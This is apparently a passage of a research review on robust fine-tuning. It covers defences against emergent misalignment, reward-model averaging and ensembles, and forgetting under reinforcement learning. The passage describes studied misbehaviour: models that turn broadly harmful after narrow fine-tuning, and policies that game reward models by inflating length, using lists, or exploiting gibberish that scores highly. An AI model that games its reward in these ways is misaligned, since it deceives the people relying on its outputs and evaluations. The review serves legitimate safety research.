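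Researchers have also mixed models that reason at length with models that answer directly. In *The Thinking Spectrum* (2025), some mixtures of Qwen3 models, at both 4 and 30 billion parameters, were more accurate than the reasoning model and wrote less. In *OckBench* (2025), a mixture reached 20.0% accuracy, between the direct model's 13.5% and the 22.0% of a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model. *GRIP* (2026) learns a separate mixing coefficient for each module of the network. These results show that a connected path can exist between fairly large models with quite different training, but they concern the balance between accuracy and output length, not robustness to shift.

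### Defences against emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model behave badly in general, a problem researchers call emergent misalignment. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may suggest self-harm when a user asks an everyday question. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, by Kaczér and colleagues, compares ways to prevent this during fine-tuning.

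They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four datasets containing insecure code or subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. They then asked each model 24 open-ended questions on other subjects and had another language model judge the answers. They also measured how often each model gave harmful answers in the field it was trained on. A good defence should reduce harmful answers on other subjects but not in the training field, where a low rate means that the model failed to learn what its training data taught.

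To see whether the defences block harmless learning, they trained other models on arithmetic with altered symbols, where a plus sign might mean multiplication.

The defences were:

- **KL penalty:** penalise changes to the model's output probabilities on the fine-tuning data.
- **LDIFS:** penalise changes to internal features, as researchers had done with CLIP.
- **Persona vector:** add an internal signal for "evil" during training, so that the weights have less need to change in that direction, and remove it afterwards.
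- **Inoculation prompt:** tell the model during training that it is a malicious assistant.
- **Mixed-in data:** add ordinary conversations equal to 5% of the fine-tuning data, chosen either at random or for their expected effect.

In the table, the rates of harmful answers are averages over the four datasets, and the arithmetic scores are averages over three sets of altered symbols. All figures are percentages.

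| Defence | Harmful answers, general questions | Harmful answers, trained field | Altered arithmetic correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 34.0 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 0.3 |
| LDIFS | 18.8 | 36.0 | 34.0 |
| Persona vector | 0.8 | 22.8 | 35.3 |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5 | 34.6 | 35.6 |
| Random mixed-in data | 2.2 | 35.5 | 33.9 |
| Selected mixed-in data | 1.0 | 36.3 | 35.7 |

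LDIFS, a method taken from image models, left the rate of harmful answers unchanged on average, and varying its strength a hundredfold made almost no difference. It also had no visible effect on how well the models learned their tasks. The penalty may therefore have been too weak to constrain the model, in which case the experiment does not show whether preserving features would help. Kaczér and colleagues did not try strengths above 1.0.

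The KL penalty cut harmful answers to general questions by 92%, but it also nearly halved harmful answers in the trained field and prevented the model from learning altered arithmetic. It did not hurt learning in a more realistic test, answering questions in Faroese, where the score rose from 41.6% to 44.6%. The penalty discourages changes to old answers, whether harmful or useful. This may explain the difference, because the arithmetic task contradicts what the model already knows, while the Faroese task mostly adds to it.

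A weaker KL penalty sometimes avoided this trade-off. With the code dataset, a penalty at a tenth of the main strength reduced general harm from 4.0% to 1.1% without reducing harm in the trained field. With the legal data, however, the same setting lowered general harm only from 25.3% to 23.5%. The protection may also be fragile, since Kaczér and colleagues cite earlier work in which broad misalignment returned after a little further training without the penalty.

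Selected mixed-in data gave the best overall result. To choose examples, the researchers compared a well-behaved model with several deliberately misaligned ones and scored each example by

(average loss of the misaligned models − loss of the well-behaved model) / (loss of the well-behaved model + ε)

where loss measures how poorly a model predicts the example's answer and ε is a small constant. A high score marks an answer that comes naturally only to the well-behaved model. They then removed refusals, which had made the fine-tuned models less coherent. To keep the test fair, they chose the examples using models misaligned on other datasets, not the one under test.

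This method gives the model examples of good behaviour in other areas, so that a model that became harmful in general would no longer fit all the training data. It does not explicitly keep the model near its starting weights or features.

On the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the average rate of general harm was 30.3% without a defence, 2.8% with the KL penalty and 4.5% with selected data. Increasing the selected data from 5% to 50% lowered the rate to 0.3%. Kaczér and colleagues did not test LDIFS at this size, and most of their scores come from single runs.

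### Whether one outcome predicts the others

The results for LoRA are the clearest evidence that success on one outcome does not guarantee success on another. In Abro and Tahir's tests, LoRA removed 86% of the losses on old benchmarks. But Kaczér and colleagues used LoRA for all their main fine-tuning runs, and without a further defence, nearly a fifth of the answers to general questions were harmful. The two studies used different models and data, but limiting the form of the weight changes, as LoRA does, was clearly not enough to preserve good behaviour.

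The KL penalty shows a different pattern. It prevented most emergent misalignment but did worse than interpolation at reducing the alignment tax.

Weight interpolation has some support on all three outcomes, but from separate experiments. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) reports that mixing a safety-trained model with its fine-tuned version limits the loss of safety while preserving task performance. *SafeMERGE* (2025) mixes in a separately trained safe model only at the layers whose safety has degraded, and reports better results than other defences on four language models. Abro and Tahir found that DG-Hard restored both safety and old benchmark scores.

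The *SafeMERGE* experiments used harmless fine-tuning data, and Kaczér and colleagues did not test interpolation, so it is still unclear whether interpolation prevents emergent misalignment. No one seems to have measured all three outcomes on the same fine-tuned models, or tested these methods on models as large as today's leading systems.

Staying close to the starting model preserves good behaviour only if that model behaved well, which is one reason benchmark scores and behaviour can move in opposite directions. In the alignment tax study, the earlier weights had better benchmark scores but the later weights had the preferred behaviour, so mixing in more of the earlier weights put that behaviour at risk. In the emergent misalignment study, the starting model was the well-behaved one, so staying close to it protected behaviour.

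## Reward models

A reward model predicts how much people would like an answer. Developers use its scores to train chatbots, so its mistakes can spread to them. Reward models start as language models and learn to score answers through fine-tuning, so they are a good test of whether robust fine-tuning helps when the pretrained model cannot yet do the task.

### Learning from preferences

The training data consist of prompts with two answers each, one preferred by a judge and one rejected. Developers replace the language model's word-predicting layer with a layer that outputs a score r(x, y) for prompt x and answer y. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, they then minimise

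loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The function σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability that the judge prefers y⁺. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred answer leads by 2 points, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13.

Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the score is the reward for training the policy, the model that writes the answers. This training usually includes a KL penalty to keep the policy close to its starting point.

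### A moving shift

A reward model's test data change as the policy learns, whereas the drawings in ImageNet Sketch stay the same however a classifier is trained. The policy's answers differ more and more from those in the preference data. This shift is harmful because training favours any answer with a high score, including those the reward model overrates. Reward hacking occurs when the policy exploits such mistakes, so that its reward keeps rising while the quality of its answers falls.

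Reward models with similar test accuracy can still disagree about which outputs are best. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 reward models of each size on each of three tasks, starting from five separately pretrained copies of T5. On held-out pairs of summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. Reinforcement learning made the models' rankings diverge further. Similarly, the CLIP runs nearly tied on ImageNet but differed under shift.

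### WARM

WARM applies the idea of model soups to reward models. Ramé and colleagues tested it on summaries of Reddit posts, using PaLM-XXS, a very small version of Google's PaLM language model. A larger version, PaLM-L, chose the preferred summaries in place of human judges. The method has three steps:

1. Fine-tune the language model to write summaries, then train a new scoring layer on its frozen features. This is linear probing, the first half of LP-FT.
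2. Fine-tune the whole model several times on the preference pairs. The runs differ in the order of the data, the learning rate and other settings, and some start from earlier checkpoints of the summary-writing model.
3. Average the weights of the resulting reward models into a single network.

The first test measured accuracy on 92,000 pairs of summaries by PaLM models. The training summaries came from versions of GPT-3, so the test involved a real distribution shift. Ramé and colleagues mixed two reward models at a time in varying proportions. All the accuracies fell between about 75.8% and 76.5%. The mixtures beat the two models' average accuracy, as linear connectivity requires, but by well under one percentage point. A larger reward model reached 80.1% on the same pairs, so by this measure increasing size helped much more than averaging.

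The second test used the reward models to train policies by reinforcement learning. In comparisons judged by PaLM-L, a policy trained for 3,500 steps with an average of six reward models won 79.4% of the time against one trained for 3,000 steps with the best single reward model.

The results differ so much because accuracy counts every pair equally, while optimisation favours the highest scores. Suppose one summary in every 1,000 is terrible but contains a phrase that makes the reward model score it above all others. Only about 0.2% of random pairs include such a summary, so the flaw lowers accuracy by about 0.2 percentage points. In best-of-n sampling with n = 1,000, however, at least one such summary appears 63% of the time (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), and the reward model then picks one. Reinforcement learning can do more damage, because it trains the policy to write such summaries more often.

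If only one of six reward models has this flaw, averaging should shrink the undeserved bonus, perhaps enough for a good summary to score higher. This would barely change accuracy but could greatly improve the policy. Ramé and colleagues also found that a reward model's accuracy did not reliably predict its usefulness. In one best-of-n test, the reward model with the second-highest accuracy under shift selected better summaries than the one with the highest.

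### Flipped labels and other limits

Human judges often disagree, so Ramé and colleagues repeated the tests after flipping 25% of the training labels. Accuracy on the shifted pairs fell to about 71%. Averaging two models' weights was slightly more accurate on these pairs than averaging their outputs, but slightly less accurate on training pairs with correct labels. This fits the earlier calculation in which weight averaging suppresses features that few runs learn. In best-of-n sampling, WARM beat the best single model by more with flipped labels than with clean ones. It also led in reinforcement learning, where the researchers used a stronger KL penalty.

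Testing with random label flips favours averaging, though, because real judges also make systematic errors that every run can learn. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that WARM would probably reproduce a preference for longer responses that its member models share.

WARM also delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. A separate, larger reward model scored the policies during training, and its scores eventually collapsed even for policies trained with WARM. Averaging ten reward models instead of six postponed the collapse but did not raise the peak score.

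The evidence comes from one summarisation task and small PaLM models. PaLM-L both supplied the training labels and judged the final comparisons, so the 79.4% win rate shows that the policy suited PaLM-L's preferences better. People might not agree, particularly if PaLM-L has biases that the reward models learned from its labels. The researchers used the shifted pairs to choose both the reward models to average and the single-model baseline, so this does not clearly favour WARM.

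### Averaging without a pretrained reward model

WARM resembles WiSE-FT, but it is a weaker test of whether weight averaging preserves what a model could do before fine-tuning. WiSE-FT averages a fine-tuned model with the original model, which can restore some of the original's behaviour. No reward model exists before fine-tuning, so WARM averages only fine-tuned models. Its success is evidence for combining several fine-tuned models.

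WARM could still preserve pretrained features as a side effect, since an average usually lies closer to the shared starting point than its members do. If six runs move equally far from that point in unrelated directions, their average moves only 1/√6, or 41%, as far. But this probably contributed little to the accuracy gain on the 92,000 pairs, because averaging two models' outputs gave almost the same accuracy as averaging their weights, without bringing the weights any closer to the starting point. Weight averaging did lead to better policies than output averaging, even when each method combined only two reward models, so it may have some additional effect that matters when a policy is optimised against the reward model.

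Starting fine-tuning from a linear probe is closer to the idea of preservation, but all the reward models, including the single ones, started this way, so the comparisons do not measure its benefit.

### Ensembles of reward models

An output ensemble keeps the reward models separate and combines their scores. This costs more than WARM, but it also shows where the models disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining five scores: taking the mean, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the mean. The penalty is the variance of the scores multiplied by a chosen constant, 0.5 in this made-up example:

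| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Answer that exploits one model | 2, 2, 2, 2, 12 | 4 | 2 | −4 |

The mean selects the second answer because one very high score outweighs the other four. The other two rules select the good answer.

Coste and colleagues used a reward model with seven billion parameters in place of human judgement, both to label the training pairs for much smaller reward models and to score the final answers. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, ensembles of the smaller models improved the final score by about 30% over single reward models. With 25% of the labels flipped, the improvement was about 75%, although averaging the ensemble's scores still led to reward hacking.

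In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced reward hacking on their own and prevented it when combined with a small KL penalty. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

Eisenstein and colleagues found less complete protection with real preference data. They compared ensembles of reward models that shared pretraining with ensembles whose members were pretrained separately, using different random seeds. In best-of-n sampling, the chosen summaries beat ordinary ones 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with a shared-pretraining ensemble and 90.0% with a separately pretrained one. A larger reward model judged these comparisons, and a differently trained judge also favoured ensembles.

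Separate pretraining more than doubled the ensemble's gain, from 2.0 to 4.7 points. WARM cannot combine separately pretrained models because it needs shared pretraining to keep the weights compatible. The result is also evidence against preservation as the main benefit, since the better ensemble's models do not share a pretrained starting point.

Some reward hacks persisted even when the reward models were pretrained separately. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the policy was trained for quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy. In each case, all five reward models gave high scores to the same flaw, so there was little disagreement to reveal it.

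Later work has tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), three scoring layers on one shared model did about as well as three separate reward models. However, *UMM-RM* (2025), which merges specialised parts of a reward model into one network, cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles resisted hacking better than ensembles of scoring layers. LoRA lets each member change its internal features, so the members can differ more.

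### GRM and the features of the language model

A more direct test of preservation comes from Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. Their method, GRM, was inspired by Kumar and colleagues' finding that a randomly initialised final layer can distort pretrained features. It keeps the language model's original word-predicting layer alongside the new scoring layer, and trains both on the same internal features:

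total loss = (1 − α) · preference loss + α · text loss

Here α is the weight on the text loss, usually 0.01, and is unrelated to mixing weights. In the version that worked best, the text loss trains the model to predict the words of preferred answers. The features can still change, but they must remain useful for writing text.

Yang and colleagues trained reward models from Gemma-2B-it, a small Google chatbot, on different amounts of data from the Unified-Feedback collection. They tested the models on held-out pairs from the same collection and on two shifted sets. HHH-Alignment covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench contains human judgements of chatbot answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

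| Training pairs | Method | Unified-Feedback (reference) | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen features | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | GRM | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen features | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | Ensemble of three | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
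| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Frozen features | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | Ensemble of three | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

With 8,000 pairs, ordinary fine-tuning scored 3.9 points higher than frozen features on reference data but 3.7 points lower on HHH-Alignment. This reward-model result matches the pattern that motivated LP-FT. With more data, ordinary fine-tuning did better than frozen features on all three sets. GRM improved on ordinary fine-tuning throughout, and with 40,000 or more pairs its gain was largest on HHH-Alignment. With 400,000 pairs, it gained 6.4 points there and 1.1 on reference data.

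Preservation may not explain all of these gains, because the text loss also trains the model on examples of good answers. Yang and colleagues therefore replaced those answers with general text from books, web pages and scientific papers, which contains no information about the judges' preferences. With 400,000 pairs, this version kept 5.8 of the 6.4 points gained on HHH-Alignment. With 40,000, it kept half of the HHH-Alignment gain and nearly all of the MT-Bench gain. This is the best evidence that preserving a language model's general abilities makes a reward model more robust.

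GRM also held up better under optimisation. As in Coste and colleagues' tests, a larger reward model stood in for human judgement. In reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the larger model's scores soon fell with ordinary reward models but kept rising with GRM. GRM also avoided a marked decline when 25% of labels were flipped. Judged by GPT-4o, the policy trained with GRM beat one trained with an ordinary reward model on 68 of 100 prompts and lost on 27. Yang and colleagues did not compare GRM with WARM, so it is unclear which protects better against reward hacking or whether they would work well together.

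The size of GRM's advantage also depends on the baseline. On RewardBench, a broader test of reward models, Yang and colleagues report 68.2% for ordinary fine-tuning of Gemma-2B-it on 400,000 pairs and up to 71.5% for GRM. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) largely followed the same procedure, with the same starting model and amount of data, but its ordinary reward model scored 72.3%. Differences in training could therefore account for GRM's whole gain here. The gain looks more reliable with a larger starting model, Mistral-7B, and 40,000 pairs, where GRM raised the score from 68.2% to 78.3%.

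Mandal and colleagues' method is meant to guard against many possible shifts by giving more weight to the training examples that are hardest for the reward model. At its best setting it scored 72.9%, only 0.6 points above ordinary training. When they set it to guard against shifts twice as large, the score fell to 61.0%.

### Stress tests in 2026

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found that a top-ranked reward model scored gibberish optimised for high scores above GPT-5's answers, although it gave random text low scores. Searching for high-scoring text can therefore fool this reward model, but unfamiliar text alone is not enough.

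*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested subtler failures with RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 answer pairs, each with a sound answer and a flawed one. For the many questions about law and compliance, lawyers wrote or revised the sound answers. A language model then created the flawed versions by adding one flaw to each, such as a made-up authority or a missing caveat, while keeping the length and structure similar.

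Eight open reward models gave the sound answer the higher score in 67.5% to 84.1% of the test pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Every model's accuracy was below 70% on at least one kind of flaw. Larger models were not always more accurate, since one with 20 billion parameters reached 79.9% and one with three billion reached 82.8%.

One of the eight models was a three-billion-parameter GRM model. It scored 74.2% overall, slightly above two ordinary reward models with seven and eight billion parameters. The models were trained on different data, so this comparison is only weak evidence about the method. When the wrong answer was one with its caveats removed, the GRM model chose correctly only 21.4% of the time, which means it usually gave the overconfident answer a higher score.

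Liu and colleagues then repaired the models by changing only the final scoring layer. They used a small set of examples to estimate which directions in the features were associated with high scores for flawed answers, and reduced the scoring layer's reliance on those directions. The GRM model's score rose from 46.5% to 82.9% on the kinds of flaw they targeted and barely changed on the others. The repair needs examples of each kind of flaw, so it may not help with new ones. But because it left the features unchanged, they must already have contained much of the information needed to tell the answers apart. For these flaws, the main fault was in how the scoring layer used the features, and preserving the features better would not necessarily have corrected it.

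## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own answers, using scores from a reward model or an automatic check. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to copy answers from people or another model. The choice between them may affect how much a model forgets, even when developers use no method to prevent forgetting.

### The KL penalty

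Developers usually train a policy π to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

over prompts x and the answers y that the policy writes. Here r is the reward, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y, and π₀ is the anchor, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The average of the log term is the KL divergence of the policy from the anchor, and β sets how much it counts. If the anchor would give an answer 1% of the time and the policy gives it 50% of the time, the log term is 3.9. With β = 0.1, the answer loses 0.39 of its reward.

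Like L2-SP, the KL penalty pulls a model back towards its starting point. L2-SP penalises every change in the weights, even if the answers stay the same, while the KL penalty applies only to changes in the answers. The KL penalty is also calculated on the policy's current answers, so it rises if the policy starts using a strange phrase that the reward model overrates. A penalty calculated on a fixed set of answers could miss this.

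The policy can lose useful behavior with little or no penalty for diverging from the anchor. If the anchor splits its answers evenly between two good solutions and the policy keeps only one, the divergence is only log 2, or about 0.69. The penalty also covers only the training prompts, so if none of them asks for a translation, the model could get worse at translation without any penalty.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, give the ideal solution to this objective:

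π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The ideal policy is therefore a reweighted version of the anchor. Suppose the anchor answers correctly 20% of the time, and correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0. With β = 0.5, the ideal policy is correct about 65% of the time, and with β = 0.1, more than 99.9%. In both cases, the correct answers keep their original proportions relative to one another.

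### WARP

A strong KL penalty limits the reward a policy can reach, and a weak one lets it drift. Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, use three kinds of weight averaging to get a better trade-off:

1. **A moving anchor.** The anchor is a running average of the policy's own weights. Each training step moves it 1% of the way towards the current policy.
2. **Merging separate runs.** Two or more policies train separately from the same starting model, and the method then combines their weight changes.
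3. **Interpolation back to the start.** The method mixes the merged weights with the starting weights, θ = (1 − η)θ_start + η · θ_merged. Ramé and colleagues liken this step to WiSE-FT.

The mixture, usually with η = 0.3, then becomes the starting model for another round.

The moving anchor does little to preserve the starting model. The original weights make up 37% of the anchor after 100 steps and less than 0.01% after 1,000. By then the penalty mainly limits how fast the policy changes, not how far it moves. The final stage of the method restores the starting model's influence.

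The merging step differs from an ordinary soup. Ramé and colleagues found that the weight changes from separate runs were nearly at right angles. As with WARM, a plain average therefore lies closer to the start, with only 71% of the length for two equal changes. WARP uses spherical interpolation, which for two runs gives

θ_start + [sin((1 − λ)Ω)/sin Ω] · δ₁ + [sin(λΩ)/sin Ω] · δ₂

where δ₁ and δ₂ are the weight changes, Ω is the angle between them and λ sets their shares. With λ = 0.5 and a right angle, each change counts for 0.71 instead of 0.5, and the result keeps its full length. This gave higher reward than plain averaging but a slightly higher KL divergence.

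Ramé and colleagues tested WARP on Google's Gemma 7B. Without a KL penalty, reward rose quickly, but the KL divergence reached 200 within about 1,000 steps, which they attribute largely to reward hacking. With a fixed anchor and a penalty strength of β = 0.1, reward soon stopped improving. The moving anchor achieved more reward at a given KL divergence. Interpolating the weights back toward their initial values improved the trade-off further, because the divergence fell proportionally more than the reward. Merging up to five policies helped, as did repeating the procedure, though with diminishing returns.

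Another evaluation compared answers side by side on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, where positive scores favour the Gemma model. Against Mixtral 8x7B, a larger open model, a single policy with the moving anchor scored 0.07. WARP scored 0.13 after one round and 0.18 after three, and did not improve after that.

These experiments differ from the CLIP experiments in their starting model and main measure. The starting model was already instruction-tuned, so interpolation moves the weights back toward that model rather than the original pretrained one. The main measure is reward at a given KL divergence from the starting model, not accuracy under shift. Ramé and colleagues treat this divergence as a sign of forgetting, but mixing in the starting weights lowers it almost by construction. They also trained with their largest reward model, so they had no stronger one to check the rewards.

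Standard benchmarks test abilities more directly. WARP's third-round model beat the public Gemma 7B 1.1 release on all six benchmarks, by an average of 5.5 points. The gap was largest on school mathematics (66.8% versus 55.6%) and smallest on general knowledge (57.6% versus 56.4%). WARP's higher reward therefore did not come with a broad loss of ability. But Gemma 1.1 was neither the starting model nor the same training run without WARP, so the comparison does not show how much ability interpolation preserved.

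### RL's Razor

If reinforcement learning causes little forgetting, interpolation may have less to repair. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning on four new tasks. For three of them, they trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, then measured its earlier abilities on six benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense and programming.

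The fourth task used OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. In a simulator, the robot learned to pick up a can, and the researchers checked whether it could still open and close drawers.

In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning used only success or failure as the reward, with no KL penalty. For supervised fine-tuning, the example answers came from DeepSeek R1 in mathematics and GPT-4o in chemistry, and the successful robot movements came from another robot model. The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and kept those with the best trade-offs between performance on new and old tasks, so that they could compare the two methods at equal performance on the new task.

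Reinforcement learning preserved old abilities better than supervised fine-tuning on all four tasks. With reinforcement learning, the language models' scores on benchmarks of old abilities stayed nearly flat as the models improved on the new tasks. When the new task was mathematics, even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp loss of old abilities. In chemistry and tool use, the loss was modest at first but grew quickly at higher accuracy. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated the supervised chemistry runs on larger Qwen models, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and found the same trade-off.

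They then looked for a measure that would predict forgetting, using a small network that they could train hundreds of times. The network first learned to classify clothing and to label digits by whether they were even or odd, so any even digit was a correct label for an even digit, and likewise for odd digits. After training it further on digits alone, they measured forgetting as the drop in its accuracy on clothing. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting each measure explained.

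| Change between the original and fine-tuned network | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| KL divergence on the new task, original to fine-tuned | 0.96 |
| KL divergence on the new task, fine-tuned to original | 0.93 |
| Total variation (another distance between outputs) | 0.80 |
| Weights, scaled by importance | 0.58 |
| Internal features | 0.52–0.55 |
| Weights, unscaled | 0.34 |

In the language models, the first measure explained 71% of the variation. It needs no data from the old tasks, so developers could monitor it during fine-tuning.

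L2-SP and LDIFS limit changes in weights and features, respectively. If the low scores for these changes hold more widely, both penalties target poor predictors of forgetting. That would fit the emergent misalignment experiments, where a KL penalty had a large effect and LDIFS had none. However, the full comparison of measures comes from one small network.

Supervised fine-tuning can also cause little forgetting if its examples are well chosen. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the correct digit labels closest to the original network's outputs, and training on these caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In a separate test, supervised fine-tuning on answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting. The outputs a model is trained to produce therefore seem to affect forgetting more than the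 training algorithm does.

### Why training on its own answers keeps a model close

The theoretical argument in *RL's Razor* assumes that each answer is either right or wrong. Suppose a model gives answer A 60% of the time, B 10% and C 30%, where A and B are right. Discarding the wrong answers leaves A at 86% and B at 14%. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, of all distributions that give only right answers, this filtered one has the lowest KL divergence from the original. Here the divergence is −log 0.7, or 0.36. A model that copies a teacher who always answers B is also always right, but its divergence is log 10, or 2.3.

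In reinforcement learning, the policy repeatedly generates answers, the reward identifies the correct ones, and training moves the policy towards them. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this process converges to the policy closest to the starting one among those that always answer correctly. Supervised fine-tuning moves the policy towards its training examples, which may take it far from the starting policy.

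The theorem's conditions include a mathematical form that neural networks do not generally have. The theorem also concerns the divergence from the fine-tuned model to the original, while the best predictor of forgetting is the divergence from the original to the fine-tuned model. The two predicted forgetting almost equally well in the small network, so this difference may not matter much in practice.

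The right-or-wrong reward is a more important restriction. Under it, a policy that always answers correctly cannot score any higher, whereas a learned reward model can keep giving higher scores to stranger answers. This may explain why Gemma moved so far without a penalty, and it could also help explain why preference training produced an alignment tax. The tendency to stay close therefore does not hold for every kind of reward.

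The policy must also succeed occasionally before training, or it has no right answers to learn from. WiSE-FT similarly needs a usable starting model.

Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the chemistry task to test which part of reinforcement learning reduces forgetting. Two methods trained the model on its own answers and two used fixed answers, and only one method in each pair also learned from wrong answers. Both methods that used the model's own answers caused less forgetting, while learning from wrong answers made little difference.

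### Replications and the learning-rate objection

Chen and colleagues independently found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models, in work that appeared in 2025 and at a major conference in 2026. The table gives percentage-point changes for their two larger models. A negative loss means scores on the other tasks rose.

| Model and new task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: loss elsewhere |
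|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

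Removing the KL penalty from reinforcement learning changed little, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions. Chen and colleagues therefore also attribute the reduced forgetting to training on the policy's own answers. Collecting fresh answers from the model at the start of each pass through the data was enough to greatly reduce forgetting in supervised fine-tuning.

One of their results is hard to reconcile with the theory. Models fine-tuned on the original model's own correct answers still forgot a great deal, even though this filtered distribution should require the smallest change. One possible reason is the high default learning rate of 0.0001. At 0.00001, the models forgot less but also learned less, even with more training.

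In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue that training settings such as learning rate and batch size cause much of the apparent difference in forgetting between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They reran the case in which Chen and colleagues had found the most forgetting, Llama learning general knowledge. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, supervised fine-tuning matched reinforcement learning on the new task, and the model lost essentially none of its old abilities. For Qwen 2.5 7B on tool use, gentler settings lowered the score on the new task by 1 point and reduced forgetting on the old tasks by 9 points.

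Joshi and colleagues also compared supervised fine-tuning with SDFT, which trains a model on its own answers without using rewards. A slowly changing copy of the model is given an example solution and guides the model as it generates an answer. For each method, they chose the settings with the highest sum of gains on the new task and changes on nine kinds of old task. The results below are for Qwen 2.5 7B, in percentage points.

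| New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss | SDFT: gain | SDFT: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Bar exam questions | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

The methods are about equal on the first two tasks, but SDFT is clearly better on the bar exam. When Joshi and colleagues allowed a loss of at most 3 points on that task, supervised fine-tuning gained 7.3 points and SDFT gained 18.5. SDFT also kept old abilities over a wider range of learning rates. Training on a model's own answers therefore still has an advantage, but it is smaller and less general than the earlier comparisons suggested.

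The objection applies less directly to *RL's Razor*, which compared the best trade-offs from many settings. But *RL's Razor* tried no learning rate below 0.00001 for supervised fine-tuning of language models, and Joshi and colleagues did not rerun its comparison between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The dispute resembles the one over ImageNet-RIB, where gentler fine-tuning settings prevented most of CLIP's collapse.

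Other studies question how well KL divergence predicts forgetting. Chen and colleagues found that the link did not always hold in their experiments. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that a larger divergence came with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less on another. Each of its correlations is based on only six models, so neither pattern is well established. The evidence against weight distance as a predictor is more consistent, since Joshi and colleagues also found no clear difference in how far the weights moved between runs that forgot badly and runs that did not.

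*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examines the internal circuits of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct after training on science questions. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the circuits behind the model's old abilities, but supervised fine-tuning learned the new task faster. Comparing the two after equal amounts of training could therefore make reinforcement learning look better at preserving old abilities only because it had learned less of the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing models with matched performance on the new task.

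### What this means for robust fine-tuning

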